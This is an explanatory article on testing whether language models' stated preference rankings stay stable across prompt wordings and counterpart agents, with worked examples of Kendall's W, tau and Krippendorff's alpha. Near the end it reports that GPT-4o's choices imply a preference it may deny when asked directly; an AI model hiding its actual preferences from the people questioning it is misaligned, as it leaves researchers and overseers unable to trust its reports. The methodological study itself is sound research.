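# Whether Language Models' Stated Preferences Stay the Same Across Prompt Wordings and Counterpart Agents

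## What a preference ranking is and how its stability is tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will usually answer when asked what they would prefer. A researcher can ask a model which of two tasks it would rather do, or ask it to order a list of values by importance, and combine enough of these answers into a ranking. Some researchers collect these rankings to learn which values will guide a model when its instructions don't cover a situation. Others study the welfare of AI systems, where the answers already matter for policy. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the developer Anthropic committed to asking every model about its retirement before withdrawing it, and to publishing the answers.

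A ranking collected with one phrasing may not hold under another. To test this, researchers collect the ranking again under changed circumstances and measure how closely the rankings agree, often with Kendall's W, a number from 0 to 1. Concern about prompt sensitivity predates the work on preferences. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed that trivial changes in prompt format, such as different spacing or separators, could shift models' scores on tasks that have right answers. Preferences have no right answers, so when a preference changes with the format, researchers can't tell which of the two responses was mistaken.

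### Orderings, stated and revealed

Researchers ask models about options, which can be outcomes, tasks or values. Suppose a model chooses writing a poem over fixing a bug in a program, and fixing the bug over cleaning up a spreadsheet. These choices suggest an ordering, but an ordering in the strict sense must be complete and transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains both terms. An ordering is complete if, for every pair of options, the agent prefers one or counts them as equally good. Transitivity means, for example, that an agent that ranks the poem at least as high as the bug, and the bug at least as high as the spreadsheet, also ranks the poem at least as high as the spreadsheet.

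Transitivity fails when preferences run in a circle. The encyclopedia's example is a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap to a stamp she likes better. A dealer can move her from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, leaving her with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. Such circles can result from carelessness, but they can also arise when a different feature decides each comparison, such as how interesting the tasks are in the first, how useful in the second and how easy in the third.

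Preferences can also be incomplete. An agent may not have thought about a pair of options yet, the question may still be open so that further thought could settle it either way, or the options may have no common measure. In all of these cases, a researcher who insists on an answer will get one that looks like a preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing values in the abstract. Those replies made up between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the total, depending on the model. At 100 per cent, there is no ordering whose stability can be tested.

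A stated preference is what a model says it prefers when asked. A revealed preference is what a researcher infers from the model's choices or actions in a task. The distinction comes from economics, where Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely not followed his proposal. The distinction is less clear for language models than for people, because both kinds of evidence usually arrive as text. Mahajan and colleagues derived their revealed rankings from 3,000 written dilemmas in which the model picks an action. Picking an action is closer to behaviour than answering an abstract question about values, but the choice has no consequences outside the text.

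### Ways of getting a ranking

The most direct way to elicit a preference ranking is to ask a model for the whole list at once. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025) had eleven models rank six themes by their importance to the model's own optimal functioning, 20 times each. Each call yields a full ranking, but the format forces that ranking to be complete and transitive, so a model with circular or missing preferences will return a list that looks just as orderly.

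Pairwise choices can reveal those failures. Six options make 15 pairs, and the 15 answers can form 32,768 patterns, of which only 720 fit a ranking. Coin flips would produce one of those 720 about 2 per cent of the time. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) applied the method to 200 films, collecting 20,000 choices from each of eight models. Depending on the model, between 3.8 and 12.7 per cent of film triples were circular (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with the 25 per cent expected from coin flips.

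Choices are noisy, and with 200 films, researchers ask about most pairs rarely or never. They therefore fit a utility model, which gives each option a score chosen to reproduce the observed choices as closely as possible. Jee and Shaw used the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns every option a positive strength. The chance that one option beats another is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths, so an option of strength 3 should beat an option of strength 1 in three choices out of four. The fitted scores always form an ordering, even where the raw choices did not, so any write-up should also report how often the choices form circles (A over B, B over C, C over A).

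In a rating task, the model scores one option at a time, say on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researcher then sorts the scores into a ranking. Models tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Meyer and colleagues on 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires that contain items phrased in opposite directions. People who agreed with items phrased one way tended to disagree with their opposites, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. For models the correlations ran from +0.61 to +0.81, so a model that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too.

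A price measures how much of one thing a model would give up for another. A researcher can ask for the exchange rate directly or find it with a ramp, changing the terms step by step until the model switches. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, had models choose between a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure sum, which they varied from 5 to 15 tokens. The sum at which a model is indifferent is its price for the gamble. Prices give more information than ranks because they show how far apart options are as well as their order, but models also refuse to give them more often.

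### Five things a test can vary

Whether a ranking is stable depends on what the researcher changed, and people use the one word for at least five different changes.

Repeated sampling means running the same prompt more than once. The answers can differ because a language model draws each token, a word or piece of a word, from a probability distribution. Sampling stability is how often the model gives the same answer, and it measures how noisy a single answer is. Rewording the prompt while keeping its content and answer format the same tests whether the ranking depends on the particular phrasing or on its meaning.

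Mikaelson and colleagues measured noise between repeats separately from shifts between versions of a prompt. When they repeated the same prompt, the price that Claude Opus 5 put on the gamble had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens. Swapping the order of the gamble and the sure sum moved the price by 0.950 tokens, and showing all eleven sums together instead of one at a time moved it by 1.459. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, these figures were all zero or close to it. Larger spreads mean less stability, so Opus 5 was the less stable model by these figures, although one sentence in the paper describes it as the more stable one.

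Changing the instrument means asking a different kind of question about the same options. This shows whether the ranking holds beyond one kind of question, such as forced choices between two descriptions. The large study of this is Hung's, which used five instruments, 15 outcomes and eight models.

The deployment context is the job or setting in which the prompt places the model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), by Trhlik and colleagues, compares a neutral prompt with requests for a Reddit post, a news article, a vlog script and a school essay. Researchers vary the context to test whether the ranking they got from a bare question carries over to the kinds of work people give models.

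Finally, a test can vary the counterpart, the party the model is told it is dealing with, which may be a person, another model or a copy of itself. A change in the ranking across counterparts is not necessarily a defect, since a sensible agent may want different things from different counterparts. Mikaelson and colleagues run a similar test, varying whether the winnings go to a human user, another model or the model itself, though a beneficiary is not quite the same as a counterpart.

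### One test, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one model's ranking of six tasks stays the same when the wording or the counterpart agent changes. She adds three tasks to the poem, the bug and the spreadsheet: explaining fractions to a child, translating a recipe and summarising a contract. She uses pairwise choice and a neutral context throughout, so her result will hold for that instrument and context but may not hold for others.

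She first writes the six descriptions to the same length and in the same tone. A benchmark by Didenko and colleagues shows why this matters. It has 224 short scenarios, each with two courses of action that stand for opposite cultural values. Their audit showed that the second action was on average longer and more hedged than the first. In 129 of the 141 items where the audit could determine it, the second action also represented the value that the score counts. The main run kept the order fixed, so a model that simply tended to pick the second option would be scored as having a cultural orientation. A pilot had found no substantial order effect, but the records do not give its size.

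Language models often favour an option because of its position or answer letter, and sometimes the letter matters more. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues on a balanced set of 1,000 four-way questions, in which LLaMA-30B answered A 34.6 per cent of the time and D only 15.8 per cent, while GPT-3.5-Turbo favoured C. Telling the model that the order is random does not remove the bias. The researcher therefore runs every pair in four arrangements, so that each option appears first as A, first as B, second as A and second as B. A model that always picks the first option, or always answers A, then gives each option two wins and two losses, and the tally correctly shows no preference. The researcher also records the share of pairs in which the answer changes when the options swap places, because a high share means that the ranking rests on weak preferences.

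The researcher has to test every wording in all four arrangements. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compared many prompts and found that the model's tendency to choose the first option depends on the prompt. Imperative prompts favoured the first option more strongly, while prompts with a parenthesis could push the model towards the second, at least when the options were words. A prompt that favoured the first of two names was also likely to favour the first of two cities. If the researcher shuffled the arrangements only across the whole experiment, a difference between two wordings might only be a difference in their order effects.

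Four of the five wordings are paraphrases, such as "Which of these two tasks do you prefer?" and "Which of these two tasks would you rather do?" Before running anything, she has several people judge whether an answer to one question would also answer the others. "Which task are you better at?" fails that check. Adding a remark that an expert will review the choice would also fail. Mikaelson and colleagues append sentences of this sort in their 31 "semantic" variants. Their 37 "structural" variants only rephrase, for example by changing a 50 per cent chance to 5 times in 10. Both kinds are worth testing, but only the structural variants are changes of wording in the narrow sense.

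The fifth wording is a contrast that should change the answer, such as "Which of these two tasks would most people find easier?" Without it, close agreement among the paraphrases is hard to interpret, because a model that always picked the more familiar task, whatever the question, would give perfectly consistent answers. Jee and Shaw asked four models which of two films they preferred, which they liked more and which was closer to their taste. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.843 to 0.884 on average, where 1 is an identical order. As a contrast, they also asked the models to recommend a film to a general audience, and those rankings correlated with the rest at only about 0.26 to 0.31, so the models were evidently responding to what the question meant. Jee and Shaw had also set the pass mark for the paraphrases, 0.80, before the analysis, which is good practice because almost any correlation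 can seem acceptable afterwards.

Every prompt opens by saying that the model will be working with Party K. Depending on the condition, the prompt describes Party K as a person, as a language model from a different developer, as a copy of the model itself, or not at all. The prompts use a neutral placeholder because a name like "Maria" suggests a sex and perhaps a country, and a commercial model's name carries associations from the training text. Since the placeholder is the same in every condition, the name cannot explain a difference between counterparts. The condition with no description provides a baseline for the effect of mentioning a partner at all.

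**Repeats.** Each prompt goes out ten times. The number of calls multiplies quickly:

| Step | Multiplier | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from six options | 15 | 15 |
| Arrangements of order and letters | × 4 | 60 |
| Wordings | × 5 | 300 |
| Counterparts | × 4 | 1,200 distinct prompts |
| Repeats | × 10 | 12,000 calls |

That number of calls is for one model. She could cut it to 3,000 by drawing one of the four arrangements at random for each repeat, but then the ten repeats would not share a prompt, and she could not tell sampling noise from an order effect. If money is short, running fewer repeats is a better way to save. The comparisons that Didenko and colleagues review favour spending a fixed budget on balanced orders over further repeats of one order.

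The value of repeating a question depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so in principle ten repeats should give the same answer. In practice, answers can still differ slightly. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers sent a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 distinct texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are, and batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. The resulting tiny differences can change which of two nearly tied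 tokens ranks first. When the engineers removed the dependence on batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same. This kind of variation comes from server traffic rather than new random draws from the model's distribution.

To measure how little such repeats add, survey statisticians divide the number of answers by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers to each question and ρ is the correlation between them. The result is the equivalent number of independent answers. In the benchmark of Didenko and colleagues, the median ρ at temperature zero was 0.985. With 30 repeats the divisor is 29.6, so 6,750 answers are equivalent to about 228 independent ones. Across their twenty models, between 6,338 and 11,200 responses were equivalent to between 214 and 296 independent ones. With the same ρ, the researcher's 12,000 calls would be equivalent to roughly 1,200 independent answers, about one for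 each distinct prompt.

She therefore samples at temperature 1. Ten repeats can then distinguish a task that wins all ten times from one that wins six, a difference she could not see at temperature zero. Repeating a prompt makes her estimate for that prompt more precise, but even a thousand repeats would not show how the model responds to a paraphrase.

Some calls return no valid choice, and how often this happens depends on the model and the question format. Hung sorts these non-answers into deflections, hedges, refusals, malformed replies and technical errors. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a valid answer every time, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 63.3 per cent of calls and refused in 18.4 per cent. Across the eight models, a direct question about exchange rates drew 71.9 per cent valid answers, and a ramp graded in words drew 92.3 per cent. An answer can also be valid in form but uninformative, as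 when Claude gave an exchange rate of exactly zero on every item that could be scored. Hung had to exclude three of the eight models, including Claude, from the main analysis, so its results describe only the five models that answered readily.

In the six-task test, the researcher records the wording and counterpart for every non-answer. She computes each ranking twice, once without the non-answers and once counting each as half a win for each task, and reports any change of order. Didenko and colleagues made a similar check by filling gaps with the most common response to the item. This is reasonable when only 1.79 per cent of the English responses are missing, but it would be much less reasonable at Claude's rate in Hung's data. If the model declines every pair that includes the contract whenever Party K is a copy of itself, the contract cannot be ranked for that counterpart, and the researcher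 should report this failure of completeness as a finding.

She ends up with 20 rankings, one for each combination of wording and counterpart. Each ranking orders the tasks by their share of wins, with 200 comparisons per task (five opponents × four arrangements × ten repeats). She keeps the four rankings from the contrast wording separate as a check and uses the other 16 to measure agreement, counting each condition as a judge. Because the design is crossed, with every wording paired with every counterpart, she can hold the counterpart fixed and compare wordings, or hold the wording fixed and compare counterparts. She can also check whether an apparent effect of the counterpart occurs under only one wording, in which case it is probably due to the wording.

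### Three readings of the result

Researchers hold three different views about what such a table would show. Mazeika and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the rankings reflect an ordering that the model has, and that this ordering becomes more coherent as models grow. If so, the 16 rankings should agree with each other and with rankings from a different instrument. A second view is that the question format produces the ranking, so agreement between paraphrases mostly shows that the researcher asked nearly the same question several times. In that case, the 16 rankings could still agree, but the order should no longer hold once the instrument changes. A third view is that preferences depend on a role or context, so a model may reliably rank tasks one way as a tutor and another way as a negotiator. Rankings should then be consistent within a context or with a given counterpart, and differ between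 contexts or counterparts in a repeatable way. The six-task test can detect repeatable differences between counterparts, but because it uses a single instrument, it cannot distinguish a model's own ordering from one that the format produced.

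## Kendall's W and other measures of agreement between rankings

The six-task test produces 16 rankings. To measure how closely they agree, a researcher can start with Kendall's W, which Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced in 1939 for panels of judges who rank the same objects. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical, and it falls towards 0 as high ranks in some conditions cancel out low ranks in others.

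### Calculating W

As a smaller example, suppose a model ranks five options, A to E, under four wordings, with rank 1 as its favourite.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Wording 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Wording 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Wording 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Rank sum | 5 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 20 |

The formula is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

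where m is the number of rankings (here four), n is the number of options (five) and S measures how far apart the rank sums are. To get S, the researcher subtracts the average rank sum from each option's rank sum, squares the differences and adds them up. The average here is 12, so the differences are −7, −4, 0, 3 and 8, and S = 49 + 16 + 0 + 9 + 64 = 138.

W is S divided by the largest value S could take, which is m²(n³ − n)/12. If all four wordings gave the same order, the rank sums would be 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and S would reach that maximum of 160. So W = 138/160 = 0.8625.

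W is closely related to Spearman's correlation, ρ, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (complete reversal) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical rankings). The average of ρ over all pairs of rankings is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which in this example is 2.45/3, or 0.817. Averaging the six pairwise correlations directly gives the same result. Wording 1 correlates at 0.9 with each of the others, and the remaining three correlations are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8.

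This conversion matters when two studies use different numbers of rankings. An average correlation of 0.5 gives a W of 0.75 with two rankings, 0.625 with four and 0.53 with 16. A researcher who tested fewer wordings would therefore report a higher W for the same average correlation.

### Ties

Two tasks can win equally often, in which case each gets the average of the ranks they would have filled. Suppose wording 2 could not separate B from C, so that both rank 2.5. S becomes 142.5, and the formula above gives 0.891. That figure is slightly too low, because a ranking with ties has less spread and S can no longer reach 160. The corrected formula reduces the denominator to match:

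W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n) − mT)

T is the sum of t³ − t over every group of t tied options in all the rankings. With one tied pair, T = 6 and the corrected W is 0.902.

The correction is small for a single tie, but it can be very large. If all four wordings put A first and leave the other four options tied, the rankings are identical, yet the uncorrected formula gives 0.5. The corrected formula gives 1, which is the right figure for agreement, but a reader who saw only that figure might assume that the model ranks all five options when it only prefers A to the rest. A report of W should therefore include the number of ties.

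### Chance level and significance

Unrelated rankings have an average correlation of 0, and putting 0 into the conversion formula gives a chance level of W = 1/m for m rankings. That is 0.5 for two rankings, 0.25 for four and 0.0625 for the 16 conditions of the six-task test. A W of 0.5 is therefore no evidence of agreement between two rankings, but it is far above chance across 16.

Random rankings sometimes agree by luck, so the researcher also needs to know how often they would produce a W at least as high as the one she observed. She can estimate this with the Friedman test, a test of whether the options' average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. Its statistic is m(n − 1)W, which she compares with a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example, the statistic is 13.8 with 4 degrees of freedom. According to that distribution, random rankings would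 produce a value at least this high about 8 times in 1,000.

The chi-squared distribution is only an approximation, and Pierre Legendre found in simulations published in 2005 that the test based on it is too conservative when there are few judges. A permutation test avoids the approximation. The researcher shuffles each ranking at random, computes W, repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled W is at least as high as the original. The example is small enough to check every possible combination of rankings instead of a random sample. With one ranking held fixed, the other three can be arranged in 1,728,000 ways, and fewer than 3 in 1,000 of these give a W of 0.8625 or more.

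Didenko and colleagues reported W values alongside a chance level for their benchmark of cultural values. The benchmark has two axes, sacred to secular and obedient to emancipative, and a model's score is the share of its answers on the secular or emancipative side. They ranked twenty models by score within each of four decision roles (advising, acting as an agent, choosing for someone else and judging someone's behaviour) and within each of seven themes, such as family and work. They also ranked eleven of the models in English and in Russian, and at two temperatures. For each comparison, they estimated the chance level by simulating 20,000 sets of random rankings.

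| What varied | Axis | Rankings | W | 95% of random sets fall below | Average ρ | Average ρ if fully stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision role | Emancipative | 4 | 0.740 | 0.373 | 0.653 | 0.798 |
| Decision role | Secular | 4 | 0.510 | 0.373 | 0.347 | 0.559 |
| Theme | Emancipative | 7 | 0.651 | 0.219 | 0.593 | 0.685 |
| Theme | Secular | 7 | 0.497 | 0.219 | 0.413 | 0.436 |
| Language | Emancipative | 2 | 0.951 | 0.764 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
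| Language | Secular | 2 | 0.895 | 0.764 | 0.791 | 1.000 |
| Temperature | Emancipative | 2 | 0.983 | 0.759 | 0.966 | 1.000 |
| Temperature | Secular | 2 | 0.994 | 0.764 | 0.989 | 1.000 |

All eight values of W exceed the simulated threshold, which random rankings reach one time in twenty. For language on the secular axis, W is well above this threshold, but the Friedman test gives a p-value of 0.057, slightly above the usual 0.05 cutoff. The simulation is more reliable here because there are only two rankings.

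The table also shows why raw values of W can mislead. On the secular axis, W is slightly higher for decision role (0.510) than for theme (0.497), which suggests that changing the role disturbs the ranking less. The average correlations, 0.347 for role and 0.413 for theme, suggest the opposite. The two measures give different orderings because there are four roles and seven themes.

Better-than-chance agreement is a low standard for paraphrases. The permutation test's null hypothesis is that the wordings produce unrelated rankings, which nobody expects from two versions of the same question. Even questions that mean different things can pass the test. For two rankings of 200 films, the weak correlations from Jee and Shaw's contrast prompt are still far beyond chance. A pass mark like theirs is more informative than a significance test for judging whether two wordings measure the same thing.

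### How noise lowers W

A perfectly stable ranking will not reach a W of 1 if it is measured with too little data. In the benchmark of Didenko and colleagues, each role had its own 28 scenarios per axis and each theme its own 16, so a model's score depended partly on which scenarios fell in which group. To estimate how much this mattered, they moved scenarios between groups in 800 rotations and recomputed the correlations. The last column of the table gives the resulting correlation to expect if roles and themes had no effect on the order.

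This changes how the weaker results should be read. For theme on the secular axis, the average correlation is low, at 0.413, but full stability would give only about 0.436, and 29 per cent of the rotations came out below 0.413. The data are therefore compatible with an order that does not depend on theme. For decision role on the same axis, the observed 0.347 is far below the 0.559 expected under full stability, so the order of the models does depend on the role.

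The language and temperature comparisons used the same scenarios in both conditions, so the only noise was variation between repeated runs. Didenko and colleagues randomly split the runs of one condition in half and found a correlation of 1.000 between the halves, because repeats at temperature zero barely differ. Noise between runs therefore can't explain the lower values in the language comparisons, which went down to 0.791.

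In the six-task test, the researcher can split the ten repeats of each prompt into halves and build a ranking from each. If the two rankings correlate at only 0.9, she should not expect rankings from two different wordings to correlate much more strongly. The split slightly underestimates the reliability of the full data, because each half has only five answers per prompt.

Noise also distorts margins of error. To calculate an interval for each W, Didenko and colleagues resampled the original scenarios 2,000 times and recalculated W each time. Resampling adds noise, which tends to lower W. For theme on the emancipative axis, the interval ran from 0.455 to 0.629, which excludes the original W of 0.651. The lower end of such an interval is still useful as a cautious estimate, but the true agreement could be higher than the upper end.

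### Disagreements that barely change W

Suppose a model ranks ten options under ten conditions. Five rankings are identical, and the other five are the same except that the top two options, A and B, are swapped. The rank sums are 15, 15, 30, 40 and so on up to 100, which gives S = 8,200 out of a possible 8,250 and a W of 0.994. Yet the model ranks A first in five conditions and B first in the other five, so a researcher could not use these data to determine which option it would choose first.

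W would also be 0.994 if the swaps affected ninth and tenth place, because the formula weights all positions equally. For most purposes, a change of favourite matters more than a change at the bottom of the list.

A small difference between rankings lowers W more when there are fewer options. Swapping two neighbouring options in one of two identical rankings lowers W by 0.006 when there are ten options and by 0.25 when there are three. Short rankings also match by chance more often. Two random rankings are identical one time in six with three options, compared with one time in 720 with six. The average W for m random rankings is 1/m regardless of the number of options, but individual values vary more when there are few options. For four random rankings, the standard deviation of W is 0.15 with five options and 0.07 with twenty. Two values of W are therefore hard to compare unless the rankings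 cover a similar number of options.

A few ranked items can also move a long way even when W is fairly high. W was 0.740 across decision roles on the emancipative axis, yet the model T-lite moved from 19th place to 4th. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second in every role on both axes. Didenko and colleagues found that rankings were stable at the top and bottom of the table but not in the middle, which is common when the middle scores are close together.

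Because W uses only ranks, it also does not measure how strong the preferences are. Under one wording, the favourite task might win 90 per cent of its comparisons and the least favoured 10 per cent. Under another, those shares might be 52 and 48 per cent. If the order of the tasks is the same, W is 1, although the model is close to indifferent under the second wording. Researchers should report the win shares beside the ranks.

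Combining different kinds of change into one W can cause a more serious misreading. Suppose that in the six-task test, wording makes no difference, and the model gives the same order when Party K is a person, another developer's model or undescribed, but reverses it when Party K is a copy of itself. Comparing the four counterparts under any one wording gives a W of 0.25, which is the chance level for four rankings. Someone who saw only that figure would conclude that the rankings were random, when the model is responding consistently to the counterpart. Comparing the four wordings for any one counterpart gives a W of 1, which makes the pattern obvious. The researcher should therefore calculate W separately across wordings and across counterparts, and look at the average ranking for each counterpart, before she pools all 16 rankings.

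### Options as rows or models as rows

In the worked examples the researcher ranks options, so W measures how consistent one model's ordering of those options is, whereas Didenko and colleagues ranked models, so their W measures how consistent the ranking of models is. Papers often call both "stability" and compute them with the same formula, but they are different properties.

A small invented case shows how far apart the answers can be. Three models rate two options from 1 to 10 under two wordings.

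| | Wording 1, option A | Wording 1, option B | Wording 2, option A | Wording 2, option B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 9 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Model Y | 8 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Model Z | 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

X gives the highest rating and Z the lowest in every column, so the ranking of the models never changes and W is 1. But every model prefers A under the first wording and B under the second.

The league table can also change while each model's preferences stay the same. If all three models rate A at about 9 and B at about 3, tiny shifts in the ratings can reverse the league table while every model still prefers A. League tables are easily reordered when models are similar, whether or not each model's own preferences are stable. This also affects how to interpret the W that Trhlik and colleagues calculated for models ranked across deployment contexts.

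Didenko and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not test whether the order of values within each model stays the same, a property psychologists call ipsative stability. They cite Kovač and colleagues, who gave 21 models a 40-item questionnaire on values and found ipsative stability ranging from 0.17 to 0.84. Because this range is so wide, a single figure for the whole panel would be a poor guide to any particular model.

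The benchmark does not test rewording either. Didenko and colleagues used a single prompt template, as they note in the limitations section, although one sentence in their discussion describes the results as robust to variations in prompt formulation. For evidence on wording, they cite Mizrahi and colleagues, who ranked models on 25 benchmark tasks under different templates. W was below 0.55 on 10 of the tasks, and 15 tasks included a pair of paraphrases whose model rankings correlated negatively. These rankings measure performance, so they show that wording can change which model scores higher, but not that it changes what any one model prefers.

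How stable a ranking of models is depends on what is being scored. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as research agents in eight areas of the life sciences. Rankings by how many tokens and how much code the models used were much more stable across areas than rankings by how well they judged evidence. A stable ranking on an easily measured habit, such as how much a model writes, therefore doesn't imply a stable ranking on judgement.

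### Other measures of agreement

Kendall's tau, which Maurice Kendall published in 1938, is the share of option pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. In the worked example, tau averages 0.70 across the four wordings, which means that two wordings agree on an average of 8.5 of the 10 pairs. Tau suits rankings built from pairwise choices because it converts directly into the chance that a preference between two options stays the same when the wording changes. A variant, tau-b, corrects for ties.

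Tau and W can differ noticeably when one option moves a long way. If option E jumps from last place to first and the other four keep their order, Spearman's ρ between the old and new rankings is 0, so W is at its chance level of 0.5. Six of the ten pairs are unchanged, and tau is 0.2. W squares the size of each move, so one large move counts for more than several small ones. This may suit a researcher who is concerned about large shifts in a single option. Tau is easier to interpret as a general measure of how many preferences hold.

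Top-choice agreement is the share of pairs of rankings that have the same favourite. It suits settings where the model will pick only one task. In the ten-option example, where W was 0.994, only 20 of the 45 pairs (44 per cent) agree on the favourite. But the measure ignores everything below first place, so two nearly equal favourites can make a mostly stable ranking look unstable.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest options in one ranking that are also among the k highest in another. With k set to 2, the ten-option example scores 100 per cent, since A and B are always the top two. This is the better measure when someone will act on a shortlist and the order within it doesn't matter. The overlap expected by chance is k/n, so it rises with k, and the researcher should choose k before seeing the results.

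Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance and negative when conditions disagree systematically. For complete rankings it is close to the average Spearman correlation. In the five-option example, alpha is 0.826 and the average correlation is 0.817. Alpha can also use incomplete data, whereas W needs a rank for every option in every condition. If refusals leave the contract without a rank for one counterpart, the researcher must drop either the contract or that counterpart before she can calculate W. With alpha she can keep both and use whatever answers exist. She should then enter scores, such as ratings, instead of ranks, because a missing option changes the ranks of the others. If the contract usually comes third, removing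 it moves every lower task up a place, and alpha would count the change as disagreement.

Social scientists often rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard anything lower. According to Didenko and colleagues, Chiu and colleagues measured alpha across five contexts in a study of how models prioritise 16 values. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, alpha was 0.762 for revealed preferences and 0.550 for stated ones. By this standard, only the revealed ranking would support even tentative conclusions.

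Applied to the two worked examples, the measures give quite different impressions.

| Measure | Four wordings, five options | Ten conditions, top two swapped in half | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 0.863 | 0.994 | 0.25 and 0.10 |
| Average Spearman's ρ | 0.817 | 0.993 | 0 |
| Average Kendall's tau | 0.700 | 0.975 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.826 | 0.993 | about 0 |
| Same favourite | 50% | 44% | 20% and 10% |
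| Overlap of top two | 75% | 100% | 40% and 20% |

The second set of rankings has a somewhat higher W, indicating almost perfect agreement, but the first set has slightly higher top-choice agreement. A sensible report on the six-task test would give W and its chance level separately for wordings and for counterparts, along with top-choice agreement to show whether the favourite stays the same. All of these measures treat the conditions as interchangeable judges and ignore how different the conditions were from each other. Four near-identical paraphrases will usually score higher than four different instruments, for which Hung's study uses another statistic, the generalisability coefficient.

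## The view that models have a stable ordering of their own

Researchers who hold this view argue that if a model's answers to thousands of separate questions all fit one scale from worst to best, the simplest explanation is that something in the model corresponds to that scale. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) made the main case for this view. It found few contradictions among models' answers, and fewer in more capable models. The paper argued against the assumption that language models only repeat opinions from their training text. If that were so, a model's answers should be unrelated and often contradict each other.

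They sampled each answer independently, so the models' consistency cannot come from looking back at earlier choices, as it might for a person filling in a long questionnaire. They also found preferences that models do not openly endorse. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly.

The influence of the training text is harder to rule out. Most writing treats $500,000 as better than $10 and an asteroid strike as a disaster, and a model that reproduced those judgements would look coherent too. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models' scales resemble one another because their training data overlaps. But they argue that a scale matters more than scattered biases, because a model can use it to choose between options.

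### From choices to a scale

Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between outcomes from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They showed the model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They ran most prompts ten times at temperature 1 and showed each pair in both orders. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they began with a random selection and then concentrated on pairs of outcomes with similar provisional scores and few earlier comparisons.

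They turned the choices into scores with a Thurstonian model, which takes its name from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the value of an outcome x as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). In each comparison, the outcome with the higher draw wins. The chance that x beats y is therefore

P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. Suppose x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. If both variances rise to 2, the fraction falls to 0.5 and the share to 69 per cent, although the means have not moved. The Bradley–Terry model has only one number per option, so it can lower that share only by moving the two options closer together.

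The Thurstonian model produces an ordering even when the choices are inconsistent, so the evidence for a stable ordering is how well the model's scores predict choices that the researchers left out when fitting it.

### How well one scale fits

Mazeika and colleagues say in their main text that they studied 23 models, but their appendix lists 33. The list ranges from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to a Llama model with 405 billion, and includes GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. More capable models chose more decisively, the scores fitted to their choices predicted held-out choices more accurately, and their preferences were less often circular. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular.

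The trend could also come from noise in the smallest models' choices. A very small model may not understand the outcomes, or may struggle to answer with a letter. Either problem would add noise, which produces circular preferences and poor predictions whether or not the model has an ordering. Because MMLU also requires letter answers, trouble answering with a letter would lower a model's results on both tests.

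A stricter test is whether a model has a utility scale in the full sense. If it does, its score for an even chance of $100 or nothing should equal the average of its scores for those two results. Mazeika and colleagues found that the gap between the gamble's score and that average was smaller in more capable models. The same was true when the prompt left the odds unstated. For example, the score for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly matched the weighted average of the scores for individual candidates.

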